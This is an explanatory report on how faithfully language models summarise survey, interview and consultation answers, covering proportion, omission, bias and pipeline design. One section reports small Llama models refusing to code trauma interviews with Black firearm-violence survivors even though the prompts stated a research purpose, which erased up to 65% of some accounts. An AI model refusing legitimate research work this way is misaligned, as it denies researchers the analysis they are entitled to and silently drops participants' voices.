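# Faithfulness of AI Summaries of Survey and Interview Data

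## What would make an AI summary of people's answers faithful?

Organisations often ask people to answer in their own words. Companies interview customers, hospitals run focus groups (group discussions led by a moderator), employers end staff surveys with an open question, and governments invite anyone interested to comment on planned laws. The answers can run to thousands of pages, and decision-makers rarely read them all, relying on a summary instead.

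Analysts used to summarise people's answers by hand. Many organisations now give part or all of the job to a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A summary's source is the set of transcripts, survey answers or submissions it summarises. A summary is faithful if it keeps the source's main content, in roughly the proportions in which people expressed it and with the meaning they gave it.

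### How analysts work through the material

Sources vary widely in form. An interview study collects many words from few people. *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis* (Ronaghi, Aveling and colleagues, 2026) uses 167 interviews about diabetes care at 12 American health centres, about 1.3 million words in all. Consultations usually mix tick-box questions with open ones. The consultation behind the Scottish Government's *A Human Rights Bill for Scotland* drew 397 responses to 52 questions, 42 of them open. Tick-box answers are easy to count, but open comments, as Transport Scotland notes in its own consultation analysis, can be ambiguous and often cover several issues at once, so someone has to sort them before they can be counted.

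Researchers usually sort people's answers using thematic analysis. *Thematic Analysis* (Braun and Clarke, 2022) defines this as a set of methods for identifying and interpreting patterns of meaning across qualitative data. In Braun and Clarke's version, the analyst first reads and rereads everything, then attaches codes, which are short labels for what a passage is about. If a patient writes "I waited three hours and nobody told me why", the codes might be "waiting time" and "lack of information". The analyst then groups codes into themes, which are broader patterns of meaning such as "patients feel forgotten", checks those themes against the coded passages and the whole dataset, defines and names them, and writes the report. Braun and Clarke distinguish a theme from a topic such as "satisfaction", which collects everything people said on the matter, including contradictions, without conveying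 what any of them meant.

In deductive coding, the analyst applies a list of codes set before the reading began. Ronaghi's team had 19 such codes, covering practices that their planned programme for the health centres already targeted. In inductive analysis, the analyst draws the codes and themes from the source itself. For the Scottish Government's *Fairer Council Tax* consultation, analysts read a sample of responses by hand, arranged the codes they found into themes and subthemes, and then used automated text analysis to extend the codes to the full set. When a model codes from a fixed list, a checker can compare its labels with a person's, one by one. Inductive work is harder to check, as Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whose Story Gets Told?*, and researchers disagree about whether interpretive research has one correct reading.

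Human analysts leave things out too. The human rights report gives the three most frequent themes for each question in full and condenses the rest. For the Scottish Government's *Scotland's draft Climate Change Plan 2026-2040*, researchers read every response but excluded those denying climate change from the thematic findings because they fell outside the consultation's purpose. Both reports explain these choices, so readers know what is missing and why. Faithfulness therefore has to depend on which omissions are acceptable and whether readers can see them, rather than on completeness.

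### Why organisations turn to language models

The main problem with hand analysis is that it takes too long. One of Ronaghi's researchers spent 20 hours applying four codes to three transcripts. The team estimated that at that pace, one health centre would take 310 hours and all twelve 93 working weeks, but they had nine months.

According to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, a page from the UK government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, manual analysis costs up to £100,000 per consultation and takes months, and the government runs about 500 consultations a year. A UK government press release from May 2025 put the yearly total at 75,000 days of work and £20 million in staff costs. The Incubator has built a tool called Consult to reduce this work. Early testing suggested that Consult would cost 400 times less than manual analysis, but the Incubator was still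 trying it on a small number of live consultations and planned a wider roll-out for 2027.

Academics have similar motives but more reservations. Schroeder, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 qualitative researchers in mid-2024 for *Large Language Models in Qualitative Research*, 14 of whom were actively exploring language models for collecting or analysing data. The main attractions of automated coding were saving time and avoiding tedium. Several researchers objected that their understanding comes from doing the slow manual work. Subbiah and colleagues have a related worry that people who ask a model for the key themes of a long document are often trying to avoid reading it, so they have no way of noticing when the themes are inaccurate.

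### Opinions are not a news article

Researchers have been checking machine summaries for years, but much of that work has focused on news. A news article normally gives one account of events, and its writer has already decided what matters most. A summary can shorten that account, and a checker can compare each sentence of the summary with it.

In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) argue that condensing opinions works when the sources broadly agree. When the sources conflict, they contain no single coherent account, so any such account comes from the summariser, which usually reports a consensus that nobody reached. In a large set of film reviews, they found that critics directly opposed one another on at least one aspect, such as plot or pacing, for about 40% of films. Some strong models, including GPT-5, still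 summarised the disagreement reasonably well in their tests, but smaller or differently trained models did much worse.

Malon (2023), in *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization*, noted that earlier work on product reviews treated a statement as fully faithful if even one review supported it. One good source can establish a fact but not what customers in general think, so Malon proposed counting how many reviews imply each statement. Human-written summaries also do poorly on this measure. On a 0-to-1 scale, human summaries of Amazon reviews scored 0.22 to 0.24, against 0.18 to 0.19 for sentences picked at random, while a program that searched for widely supported sentences reached 0.47. Human summaries are therefore an unreliable standard for judging proportion, even when the writer has only eight reviews to read.

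Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) observe in *DIAL-SUMMER* that a summary of a dialogue has to gather points scattered over many turns and change "I" to "he", "she" or "they", and that evaluation methods developed for news mostly ignore both steps. When a summary covers people's opinions, each contributor can also fairly ask whether theirs is included. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), 4,500 raters each wrote down their own view of a public question before judging a summary on several criteria, including representativeness, meaning how well it captured their own opinion.

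### Five tests of faithfulness

It helps to break faithfulness into five tests: support, coverage, proportion, attribution and meaning.

Support is the share of a summary's claims that the source backs up. Coverage is the share of the source's distinct views or important content that the summary includes. A summary with one true sentence has perfect support but very low coverage. *In your own words* (2026), a study of free-text survey answers about race, gender and sexual orientation, checks the two separately. To see whether 24 machine-found themes were really present in the responses, the researchers compared the model's labels with human labels on 100 responses per theme. They also looked for ideas the method had missed, which were generally rare, appearing in 1% to 10% of the sampled responses. Asking for more themes recovered many of these ideas but also produced overlapping themes.

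Coverage is the hardest of the five to score, because someone has to decide what counted as important. Ramnath and colleagues had people mark up 192 summaries that the model Llama 3.3 70B had written of chats between a person and an AI assistant. They found that 73% of the summaries fell short if any missing detail counts as a fault, but 30% did if a summary only has to acknowledge each turn of the conversation. An omission here means relevant content that the summary leaves out, so a coverage figure means little unless its author explains what counted as relevant.

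Proportion concerns whether words such as "most" match the number of people who gave an answer. In formal semantics, "most" means more than half of the named group, and *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (Eida, Anand and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition. Ordinary reports use quantity words more loosely. The Scottish Government's human rights analysis uses "a majority" only for more than 50% of those who commented on a question, and "a few" for around six to nine respondents. The same government's *Mobile Homes Act 1983* consultation analysis uses "the majority" for over four-fifths, "many" for more than half, and "a few" for up to five. The two ranges for "a few" don't overlap, so readers can't tell how many people the phrase refers to in a language model's summary unless the summary defines it.

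Attribution means matching each statement to whoever made it. In a meeting or a focus group, a summary can fail at this by swapping two speakers. In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) looked for wrong answers from AI meeting assistants and found that speaker misattribution, unjustified quantities and overconfident paraphrase together made up more than 60% of the failures. In surveys and consultations, the mistake more often involves groups. Two-thirds of the responses on the human rights bill came from organisations, and the respondents were self-selected, so a sentence beginning "The Scottish public wants" would attribute views to people who never took part.

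A faithful summary also preserves the meaning of an answer, including its tone, context and cause. Subbiah and colleagues describe an interview in which a man recounted early success at school and then a slide into addiction, which he connected with his family. A model's summary reduced this to a life that had revolved entirely around addiction. Another interviewee, who is Black, described growing up with few positive encounters with white people, and the summary turned this into "hatred for white people". Smaller changes in meaning also count, and Ramnath and colleagues list exaggeration, turning a question into a statement, and adding a reason the speaker never gave for a remark.

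A summary can pass one of these tests and fail another. Eida and colleagues asked models for statements about data tables, such as "Most people over 70 are self-employed or retired", and used code to check each one against the table. Every statement from the small model Llama 3.1 8B referred only to people and categories in the table, yet only 48.7% of its statements were true. The larger GPT-OSS models reached at least 90%, so this weakness depends a good deal on the model. These tables contained facts and figures, which are easier to check than opinions. Ronaghi and colleagues found the same problem with real interviews. GPT-4o sometimes picked the same quotations as a researcher, and an automatic check confirmed that the quotations were in the transcripts. But its summaries of them often overgeneralised, presenting one person's remark as if it described the whole health centre.

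### Forty comments about the office

Suppose an employer asks for comments on a plan to bring staff back to the office and receives 40. Of these, 24 oppose the return, 10 support it, 3 report access problems for disabled staff and 3 are off topic. The opponents mostly cite the cost of commuting. A language model writes this summary: "Staff oppose the return. Commuting cost is the main reason. Management should subsidise travel."

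| In the summary | In the comments | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| "Staff oppose the return" | 24 of 40 oppose it | Proportion: a majority has become everyone |
| "Commuting cost is the main reason" | Most of the 24 opponents cite it | Attribution: no sign of whose reason it is |
| "Management should subsidise travel" | Nobody proposed it | Support: an added conclusion |
| Nothing on support for the return | 10 support it | Coverage: omission |
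| Nothing on disabled access | 3 report problems | Coverage: omission of a minority view |
| Nothing on the off-topic comments | 3 are off topic | None, though a count would help |

The opening sentence is the kind of claim that a check can miss. Many comments support it, so it would easily pass under the old rule that one supporting review is enough. "Staff support the return" would pass too, since ten people wrote that. Only a count can distinguish the two claims, by showing that 60% of all comments oppose the plan, or 65% if the off-topic ones are excluded. That share is "a majority" on the human rights scale and "many" on the mobile homes scale. Neither scale supports saying simply "staff", which also includes every employee who didn't write.

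The line about commuting cost is nearly right. "Mostly" means at least 13 of the 24 opponents, which could be as little as a third of everyone who commented. The line also presents the reason people mentioned most often as the "main" reason, but someone who mentions the fare may care more about the lost hours. "Opponents most often cited commuting cost" would fix both problems.

The travel subsidy is the worst fault because it looks like a request from staff. It is an added conclusion, which is a cause, recommendation or generalisation that no respondent gave and that the source does not establish. A subsidy might be a good idea, but including it turns a complaint into a demand, and a manager who pays for it may believe that staff asked for it.

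The three comments about disabled access are a minority view, at 7.5% of the total, and any summary that keeps only the most common points will drop them. Yet they may matter more to the decision than another ten complaints about fares, since an employer can have legal duties towards disabled staff. It would also be wrong to add them to the opponents to make 27, because reporting a barrier is different from opposing the plan.

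A faithful version is barely longer: "Of 40 comments, 24 oppose the return, most often citing commuting cost, and 10 support it. Three report access problems for disabled staff. Three are off topic." An analyst who likes the idea of a travel subsidy can add it in a separate paragraph as their own suggestion.

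## How does a model turn thousands of answers into a report?

Software uses three main designs to summarise thousands of answers. The simplest puts every answer into one prompt, the text a model receives, and asks for a summary. Batch designs summarise the answers in groups and then merge the group summaries. In staged analysis, the model drafts a list of themes and matches every answer to it, so that ordinary code can count the matches. All three can produce the same kind of report, with a few themes under headings and words such as "many" or "some", so readers often can't tell which design an organisation used.

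### Everything in one prompt

This design only works if the answers fit in the model's context window, the largest number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it can take in at once. GPT-4o's window held 128,000 tokens when Ronaghi and colleagues used it on their health-centre interviews. The transcripts from each centre totalled 157,179 tokens on average, and six of the twelve centres exceeded the limit. Single interviews fitted easily, at about 11,000 tokens each, but when the researchers sent a whole interview with the definition of one code, the output was vague and missed relevant passages.

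Context windows have grown since then. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* lists a window of 1 million tokens for that model, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Ronaghi's transcripts had about 1.4 tokens per word, and at that rate a million tokens would hold about 14,000 answers of 50 words each. Anthropic says Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks.

Performance still drops as inputs get longer, though. Agentpedia, a secondary source, reports Anthropic's own results for the closely related Claude Mythos 5 on GraphWalks, a test of tracing links through a network described in the prompt. Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 with 256,000 tokens of input and 79.4 with a million. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1 over the same increase. Tracing links is very different from summarising opinions, but both tasks depend on using the whole input.

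*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a task closer to survey work. Each prompt is filled with short texts that are easy to label one at a time, for example as positive or negative, and each text has a date and a user number. The model must say how many texts have each label, or whether the mix changed after a certain date. Most models scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens. When the researchers wrote the correct label beside every text, scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, so most of the difficulty lay in finding and adding up the right items. A model can therefore understand each comment in a survey and still misjudge how many people made the same point.

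These scores make the models look worse than they would in a consultation, partly because the marking is strict. A count of 45 where the truth is 50 scores 0.24 out of 1, although an error of that size would hardly mislead a minister. Some models also lost marks by giving no answer, which users would notice. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro returned nothing for 45% of the questions because it used up its allowance while reasoning, and GPT-5.2 attempted only 32%. GPT-5's result is more worrying, since it attempted 83% of the questions and got fewer than half of those right.

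An answer's position in the prompt matters too. Earlier models made poor use of material in the middle of a long input, a problem researchers called "lost in the middle". *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) tested whether this problem persists in five newer models, which summarised 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. A separate model reconstructed each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and the researchers scored how closely each reconstruction matched the original speech.

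The size of the effect depended heavily on the model. The curve that Cunningham and colleagues fitted for Claude Sonnet 4 predicts a score of about 0.46 out of 1 for the first speaker in a debate and about 0.17 for a speaker halfway through. The drop for GPT-5 was much smaller, from 0.50 to 0.42. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, left out many mid-debate speakers. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly change this bias. Survey answers have no natural order, so the respondents who are represented least well may simply be the ones in the middle of the spreadsheet. Shuffling the rows would only randomize which respondents those are.

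### Summaries of summaries

Batching began as a way round small context windows. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) describes two versions, both taken from Chang and colleagues' 2024 work on summarising whole books. In hierarchical merging, the model summarises each chunk of text separately and then merges the results. In incremental updating, it keeps one running summary and revises it after every chunk. Chang's team found that updating preserved more detail but could make long summaries incoherent, so *CourtPressGER* (2025), a project on turning German court rulings into press releases, used merging. The models Chang's team tested are now outdated, but people still use both methods.

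Each merge rewrites the text, and *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) argues that every rewrite risks losing or inventing content. Merging 20 batch summaries one at a time takes 19 merges, and the text from the first batch goes through all of them. Merging in pairs takes five rounds, so each batch's text is rewritten at most five times. If each rewrite has a 5% chance of dropping a particular point, the point has a 38% chance of surviving 19 rewrites and a 77% chance of surviving five. The 5% is invented, and a good model may do better, but fewer rewrites are safer at any rate of loss.

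False statements can pass into later summaries in the same way, because a model that sees only batch summaries can't check them against the original answers. *SPD-RAG* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Ou and Lapata that hierarchical merging can amplify invented content. Their remedy replaces the intermediate summaries with relevant passages from the source during merging.

Merging can also make summaries fairer. Cunningham and colleagues had the model fill in a form for each speech, listing the issue, position, argument and proposal. The model then summarised all the positions together, all the arguments together and so on, and combined those summaries at the end. This reduced the speaking-order bias in all five models. For Claude Sonnet 4, the fitted score for a mid-debate speaker rose from 0.17 to 0.26, while the first speaker's fell from 0.46 to 0.38, so part of the gain in fairness came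 from lower scores for people who had done well before. The intermediate summaries seem to matter, because merging the completed forms directly had no significant effect on the bias with either Claude model. Earlier work by Ravaut and colleagues, which Cunningham's team cites, found that hierarchical summarising helped with scientific papers and did harm everywhere else.

### A 2% view in 20 batches

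Batching has another cost that would remain even if the model made no mistakes. Take 1,000 answers in 20 random batches of 50, and a view that 20 people hold, or 2%. On average each batch contains one of them. Assume that a batch summary includes only views that at least three people mention. The chance that a given batch reports this one is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ − 50(0.02)(0.98⁴⁹) − 1,225(0.02²)(0.98⁴⁸) ≈ 0.08

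where the three subtracted terms are the chances of finding no holders, one holder and two holders. So between one and two of the 20 batches will usually report the view. If the merge in turn keeps only views that appear in at least three batch summaries, this one reaches the final report about one time in five. The same sum for other views gives a steep curve:

| Share of respondents | People out of 1,000 | Chance that one batch reports the view | Chance that it reaches the final report |
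|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.01 | 0.3% |
| 2% | 20 | 0.08 | 20% |
| 3% | 30 | 0.19 | 76% |
| 5% | 50 | 0.46 | over 99% |
| 20% | 200 | over 0.99 | almost 100% |

The table treats the batches as independent. If exactly 20 people hold the 2% view and they are randomly divided among the 20 batches, the view's chance falls further, to about one in eight.

The cut-offs are a simplification. A real model has no fixed threshold, and might keep one vivid comment while dropping a dull point that five people made. But the calculation shows that small choices can greatly change the result. If the 2% view needs only two mentions instead of three to enter a batch summary, it survives about 93% of the time. Splitting the answers into batches also makes the view look rare. In a single count of all 1,000 answers, its 20 mentions would easily pass a threshold of three.

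Real batches may not be random either. If the 20 people belong to one organisation and all replied on the same afternoon, their answers may be next to each other in the file and fall in the same batch. The summary of that batch would report their view prominently, but a merge that keeps only views found in at least three batches would then remove it.

### Themes first, then a match for every answer

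Staged analysis deals with part of this problem by going back to the original answers. One example is ThemeFinder, the open-source software behind the UK government's Consult tool. Its technical documentation, the *API reference*, gives the default settings for each step.

The first step is theme generation. The software sends the model 50 answers at a time and asks for common themes, so 1,000 answers make 20 prompts. A point that only one or two people in a batch make may never become a theme. The batches follow the order of the file unless the user chooses another grouping. *Consult*, the official record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in May 2025, describes an earlier version in which GPT-4o first judged whether each answer agreed or disagreed with the proposal, and the software then batched similar answers together. That would help a small group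 of objectors by putting their answers in batches with those of other objectors.

In the next step, condensation, the model combines overlapping themes, up to 75 at a time. If the 20 batches produced ten themes each, there would be 200 to condense. According to the documentation, the model can decide how many themes to return, but the code repeats the step while more than 30 remain, unless the number stops falling. It then runs one last pass. A rare theme can disappear when the model absorbs it into a broader one. "No step-free entrance" might become part of "office facilities", and the people who wrote about it would still count towards a total, but under a label that doesn't mention it. The code also shuffles the themes between rounds, so two runs on the same answers may produce different lists.

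In the refinement step, the model rewords the themes into a standard form. The DSIT record describes the aim as a neutral list, with no wording that implies agreement or disagreement. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, it gives "freedom of choice" as a possible theme. Neutral labels make counting easier but don't show whether a comment supports or opposes the proposal. Someone might invoke freedom of choice to oppose a ban, while someone else might argue that advertising undermines it. The theme's total includes both comments unless the analyst splits it by each person's answer to the yes-or-no question.

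The model then maps the answers to the finished list of themes, 20 at a time, and can assign each answer several or none. According to DSIT, it also records a reason for each choice. The software checks that every answer comes back and puts any the model couldn't process in a separate table for an analyst to find. If only one batch put the 2% view on the list, mapping still gives all 20 people who hold it a chance to be counted. If the view never got onto the list, their answers end up under the nearest theme or under none, so a large number of unmatched answers is a good reason to look for a missing theme.

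ThemeFinder also flags answers that contain detailed evidence, which an analyst can read first. Its optional clustering function is riskier for views held by small groups. The function targets ten themes and by default returns only those above a 10% threshold, so it would remove a 2% view even if every earlier step had kept it. Another tool, described in Dscout's *AI themes*, a help page for a commercial research product, lists up to 20 themes.

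Civil servants are supposed to review and edit the output. The developers advise against using the package for critical work yet, according to its download page, *ThemeFinder*.

Long interviews need an extra stage, because one transcript can touch on dozens of subjects. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?*, had a model extract relevant quotations before drafting themes, matching the quotations to those themes and counting them. They used the method on 1,058 interviews and on 122,191 quotations from Reddit. For the Reddit material, they refined the extraction prompt until a researcher agreed with more than 70% of the model's choices. But a researcher learns little about what a model missed by reviewing what it extracted.

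Ronaghi and colleagues searched for excerpts by similarity of meaning and gave the model only the excerpts they found. This search could miss links that a researcher would make, such as treating remarks about health education as evidence of teamwork, so the team wrote detailed sub-questions for each code. They also added versions of the sub-questions without examples, to keep the model from looking only for the examples it had seen, and questions about problems, to keep it from looking only for good news.

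### Why code should do the counting

Once every answer is labeled, a few lines of code can count the labels. The count is the same every time, and anyone can check in the table which answers make up a total. When a model reads the answers and writes "many respondents" without counting, it is giving an impression of how common a response was.

There is a technical reason to distrust the impression. In *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out that attention, the operation a language model uses to combine information from different parts of a text, takes a weighted average, which doesn't preserve the number of items behind it. For example, 0 and 2 average 1, and so does a single 1. Adding a 0 to each group changes the averages to 2/3 and 1/2, so the original average isn't enough to calculate the new one. This argument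 applies only to attention, and a model can still count by working through a list step by step. But batch summaries have the same weakness. "Most people opposed the plan" could describe 50 answers or five, and a model merging summaries without those counts can't weight them properly.

Song and colleagues also compared the two ways of counting, using Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4. Each question required a total and then a choice between two options, such as whether to escalate a fault if more than 100 users had reported it. When the records fitted in the prompt and the models read them directly, the best scores were 57% for Qwen and 80% for Gemma, compared with 50% for guessing. When the models wrote a program to do the counting, both scored 100%. That test used a different set of questions and supplied the correct labels, so it measured only the counting, not how well a model sorts opinions.

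The advantage shrinks when the model also has to do the sorting. *Oolong* questions normally come without labels. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports GPT-5's results on 199 of them, with inputs averaging 629,000 tokens. GPT-5 scored 59% with everything in one prompt, 64% when it could call itself on parts of the text, and 72% as a coding agent, which writes and runs programs.

If the model puts 30 answers under the wrong theme, the code will still count them there, and the total will be wrong. Liu's team ranked themes by the number of quotations, so someone who made the same complaint five times in an interview could count five times. To report how many people hold a view, the code has to count each person once per theme, which is only possible if every quotation is still labeled with the speaker's ID number.

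## What gets lost from individual people's accounts?

Counting each person once per theme gives a sound total, but it shows only how many people raised the subject. In an interview, people also explain what happened to them, in what order, why they think it happened and how they feel about it now. A summary has room for only a fraction of this. Several research teams have compared models' output with interviews about painful experiences, or with material from groups that rarely feature in tests of AI. They found that models omit some kinds of event more often than others and lose more detail from some people's accounts than from others'.

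### Life stories in seven sentences

Subbiah and colleagues used interviews from a long-running American study of adulthood, which asked people to describe their lives as the chapters of a book. The answers averaged about 3,000 words. The researchers could use 154 of the interviews, all with people who identified as Black or white. Their privacy agreement ruled out commercial models, so they ran three small open models on secure hardware: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The number before "B" is how many billions of parameters, the values adjusted in training, the model has.

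Each model summarized every story five times. The team prompted it for five to seven sentences on how the person finds meaning in life, followed by a list of the person's core values. The team then ran everything again with one extra sentence in the prompt that gave the speaker's race and gender.

Software compared the summaries with what people had said, measuring shared words, similarity of meaning and use of emotional language. The summaries reused people's words about equally for every group, but similarity of meaning varied. Qwen's summaries of Black men's stories were further from the originals than its summaries of anyone else's. Llama 3B's summaries were closer to white men's stories than to those of Black men or women.

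These gaps could partly reflect differences in the stories. Adding the sentence about race and gender is a cleaner test because the transcript stayed the same. When the prompt identified the speaker as a Black man, all three models became less likely to list self-awareness or growth among his values. Llama 8B listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women. Subbiah's team describe many of the shifts they measured as small, and acknowledge that some of these models may still be good enough to use.

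Three psychology students who already worked with the interviews then read eight of them in full, two from each combination of race and gender. They rated each summary's accuracy on a scale from 1 (contains incorrect details) to 4 (everything is correct), where 3 meant mostly accurate but with some unclear details.

| Model | All | Black interviewees | White interviewees | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
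| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.12 | 2.92 | 3.33 | 3.54 | 2.71 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.71 | 2.88 | 2.54 | 2.96 | 2.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.71 | 2.71 | 2.71 | 2.92 | 2.50 |

All three models did worse on men's stories. The racial gap varied by model. Llama 8B did better on white interviewees, Llama 3B did better on Black ones, and Qwen scored the same for both. The students found racial stereotypes only in summaries of Black interviewees, at rates of 8% to 21% depending on the model, and gender stereotypes more often in summaries of men.

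The table covers eight interviews, so the men's average comes from only four people. If the ratings for one man had been a point higher, that average would have risen by about a quarter of a point, more than half of Qwen's gender gap. The raters also gave the same score only 58% of the time, and their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.44. This moderate agreement is enough to show that the summaries had real problems, but too little to rank the groups with confidence.

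The students' written comments are more useful than the scores. The students repeatedly noticed that the models dropped or glossed over the gravest events. Summaries of one interview consistently left out a brother's death. A woman had talked at length about being molested as a child, but the summary of her interview didn't mention it. Another summary accurately stated that someone's father was murdered but gave no idea of what this meant to the speaker. These examples, along with the life reduced to addiction and the invented "hatred for white people", show that a model can misrepresent a person's account through omission, flat tone or false interpretation.

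The researchers give no figure for how common the omissions were. They dropped two questions about completeness after discovering that the students thought the summaries covered the whole interview instead of only the life-chapters question. Even after they removed comments affected by this misunderstanding, the complaint about missing events was still widespread.

### The pull towards resilience and growth

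The values the models listed most often were resilience, family and personal growth. Subbiah and colleagues link this to earlier research on AI-written fiction, which found that models tend to end stories positively. They argue that the summaries made people's lives sound better than the speakers had, which matters in psychology because how someone tells a hard story is part of what researchers study.

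In one example from their paper, a woman described watching her parents struggle for money and feeling so overwhelmed during training for her first job that she didn't take it. She said the episode ate away at her before she found a job elsewhere. A human-written summary includes all of this. Llama 8B's version describes a happy and simple childhood followed by a career in which she "excelled", and it lists themes including determination, gratitude, resilience and contentment. Llama's summary is shorter, so it had to omit something, but it left out these difficulties and kept her interest in ballroom dancing.

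The prompt probably made the effect stronger. A question about how someone finds meaning in life invites an uplifting answer, and few people would list despair as a core value. An organisation that asks a model for "key learnings" or "opportunities" from its staff interviews may introduce the same bias.

Models also sometimes make accounts sound more negative. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) measured how often four models changed the framing of product reviews and news interviews when summarizing them. For the interviews, GPT-3.5-turbo changed the framing in 24.8% of its summaries and Llama 3.2 3B in 22.1%. Framing shifted from negative to neutral in at least 8.9% of summaries, and from neutral to negative in 7.3% to 8.6%. Because opposite shifts largely cancel out in an average, a set of summaries can have about the right tone overall while misrepresenting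 the tone of many individual accounts.

More recent products show a similar mixture. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) covers web browsers with a built-in AI assistant. Their summaries toned down between 31% and 41% of negative articles, depending on the news outlet's political leaning. But for 159 neutral articles, all three summaries collected were more negative than the original, mainly because they gave a skewed selection of the facts. These rates may not apply to interviews, because reporters have usually already taken some of the emotion out of news articles.

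### When safety training removes the story

A summary can also lose part of an account because the model declines to process it. Developers train models to decline requests that look harmful, and someone describing a shooting may use similar words to someone threatening one.

Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, which used interviews with 21 Black men who had survived firearm violence. An experienced researcher interviewed the men between 2013 and 2015, after a trauma centre in the Washington, DC area had admitted them with violent injuries. The interviews lasted about an hour and averaged 11,500 words. Three Black women coded them by hand, merging 41 initial codes into 11 final ones, such as "masculinity", "feelings on retaliation" and "substance use".

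The researchers gave the same interviews to Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B in 118 experiments, varying the prompt and the way they divided the text. Most experiments used pieces of up to 256 tokens, about a paragraph. When the prompt asked for "codes", the models often wrote about slang, so the researchers mostly asked for "themes" instead.

On average, the models refused 44% of the requests, even though the prompts explained that the purpose was research. Refusals removed up to 65% of some men's accounts. The most common stated reason was that the description of violence was too graphic, and some refusals cited content that "promotes or glorifies violence". The models almost always refused passages containing a racial slur that the men used without hostility. They also often refused passages about sex and race, which the interviewers had asked about because the original study was partly about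 those topics.

The overall scores did not reflect the loss. Zhu and colleagues found almost no correlation between the refusal rate and the share of the 11 human codes that had a close match in the model's output. The best run of each model matched all 11. One explanation is that a theme such as retaliation comes up in many interviews, so it can survive even if the model skips nearly half of the passages. One man's description of how he was shot appears only once, so it is lost if the model skips that passage.

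The best Llama 8B run matched all 11 human codes, but it produced 6,968 codes, and only 13.8% of them resembled anything the human coders had written. When the researchers grouped the codes into a list of 45, only four of the 11 human codes still had a match. The new list included some reasonable additions, such as racial profiling by police. The smaller model's list included a code for gang affiliation, although the passages behind it were mainly about injuries and fights.

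These were very small models even for their time, and Zhu's team notes that the Llama family has a reputation for caution, so the 44% is weak evidence of what a current commercial model would do. Software can at least detect explicit refusals, count them for each respondent and send the passages to a person, much as ThemeFinder sets aside answers it can't process. Subbiah's team suspects that safety training also explains the missing childhood abuse in their study, but in that case the model wrote a fluent summary with no sign that anything had been left out. They didn't test that explanation, and ordinary compression could also have caused the omission.

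### The same record with a different name

A researcher can test whether a model treats groups differently by changing only who an account is about. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, did this with social workers' notes on 617 older people in London. Rickman made a copy of each note, changing only the person's gender, so that Mrs Smith became Mr Smith, and excluded notes that wouldn't make sense after the change, such as those mentioning a mastectomy.

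Google's Gemma 7B summarised the same records differently for men and women. It used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex", usually to describe a medical history, 167 times for men and 105 for women. For one record, it wrote that the man went into hospital with delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, but that the woman had a "healthcare journey" involving a fall and "subsequent health complications". The difference across the whole set was modest, with about 5% more physical-health terms in the men's summaries. But councils allocate care according to need, and a care manager reading the woman's summary would have less reason to act quickly.

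Rickman also checked whether Gemma had invented illnesses for the men. Across all settings, the models together invented only 18 medical terms in about 1.6 million opportunities, so the gap came from leaving out women's conditions, which a check for false statements alone would not have caught.

Llama 3 8B, tested on the same notes, showed no significant gender difference on any measure, so gender gaps are avoidable, at least in short records written in professional language. Subbiah's team found differences with a Llama model of the same size, but their data came from people talking about their own lives, and they looked at race as well as gender.

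### Why it matters who the errors affect

Many organisations interview people to compare groups, and a comparison can be wrong even when the model is right most of the time. In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) studied this with 2,407 interviews in Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, in which Rohingya refugees and local Bangladeshi residents talked about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists coded 789 of the interviews, and the researchers compared their coding on 19 codes with that of three models: ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) and two versions of Llama 2 13B. For each code, the prompt gave a detailed definition and four worked examples.

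ChatGPT agreed with the sociologists on 90.9% of its decisions, but most codes apply to few answers, so a coder who never assigned any would also be right most of the time. The F1 score is more informative. It runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of assigned codes that are correct with the share of correct codes that were found. ChatGPT averaged 0.414, and the two Llama models scored below 0.3. The researchers' own method, which trains a small model on the sociologists' codes, reached 0.542, but it learned from hundreds of coded interviews, while ChatGPT had four examples per code.

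All three language models applied most codes too often, and some codes far more than others. The sociologists found secular aspirations, such as wanting a child to live with dignity, about 1.2 times as often as religious ones. In ChatGPT's coding, the ratio was about 3, which would make these parents look much less religious than they were.

For many codes, the language models' errors were also statistically related to speakers' traits, such as refugee status, gender or education. The small trained model had this problem with one code out of 19. In the sociologists' coding, refugees were more likely than locals to express low educational ambitions for their child, but this difference disappeared when ChatGPT did the coding. ChatGPT's results instead suggested that parents had lower ambitions for sons, which the sociologists' coding didn't support.

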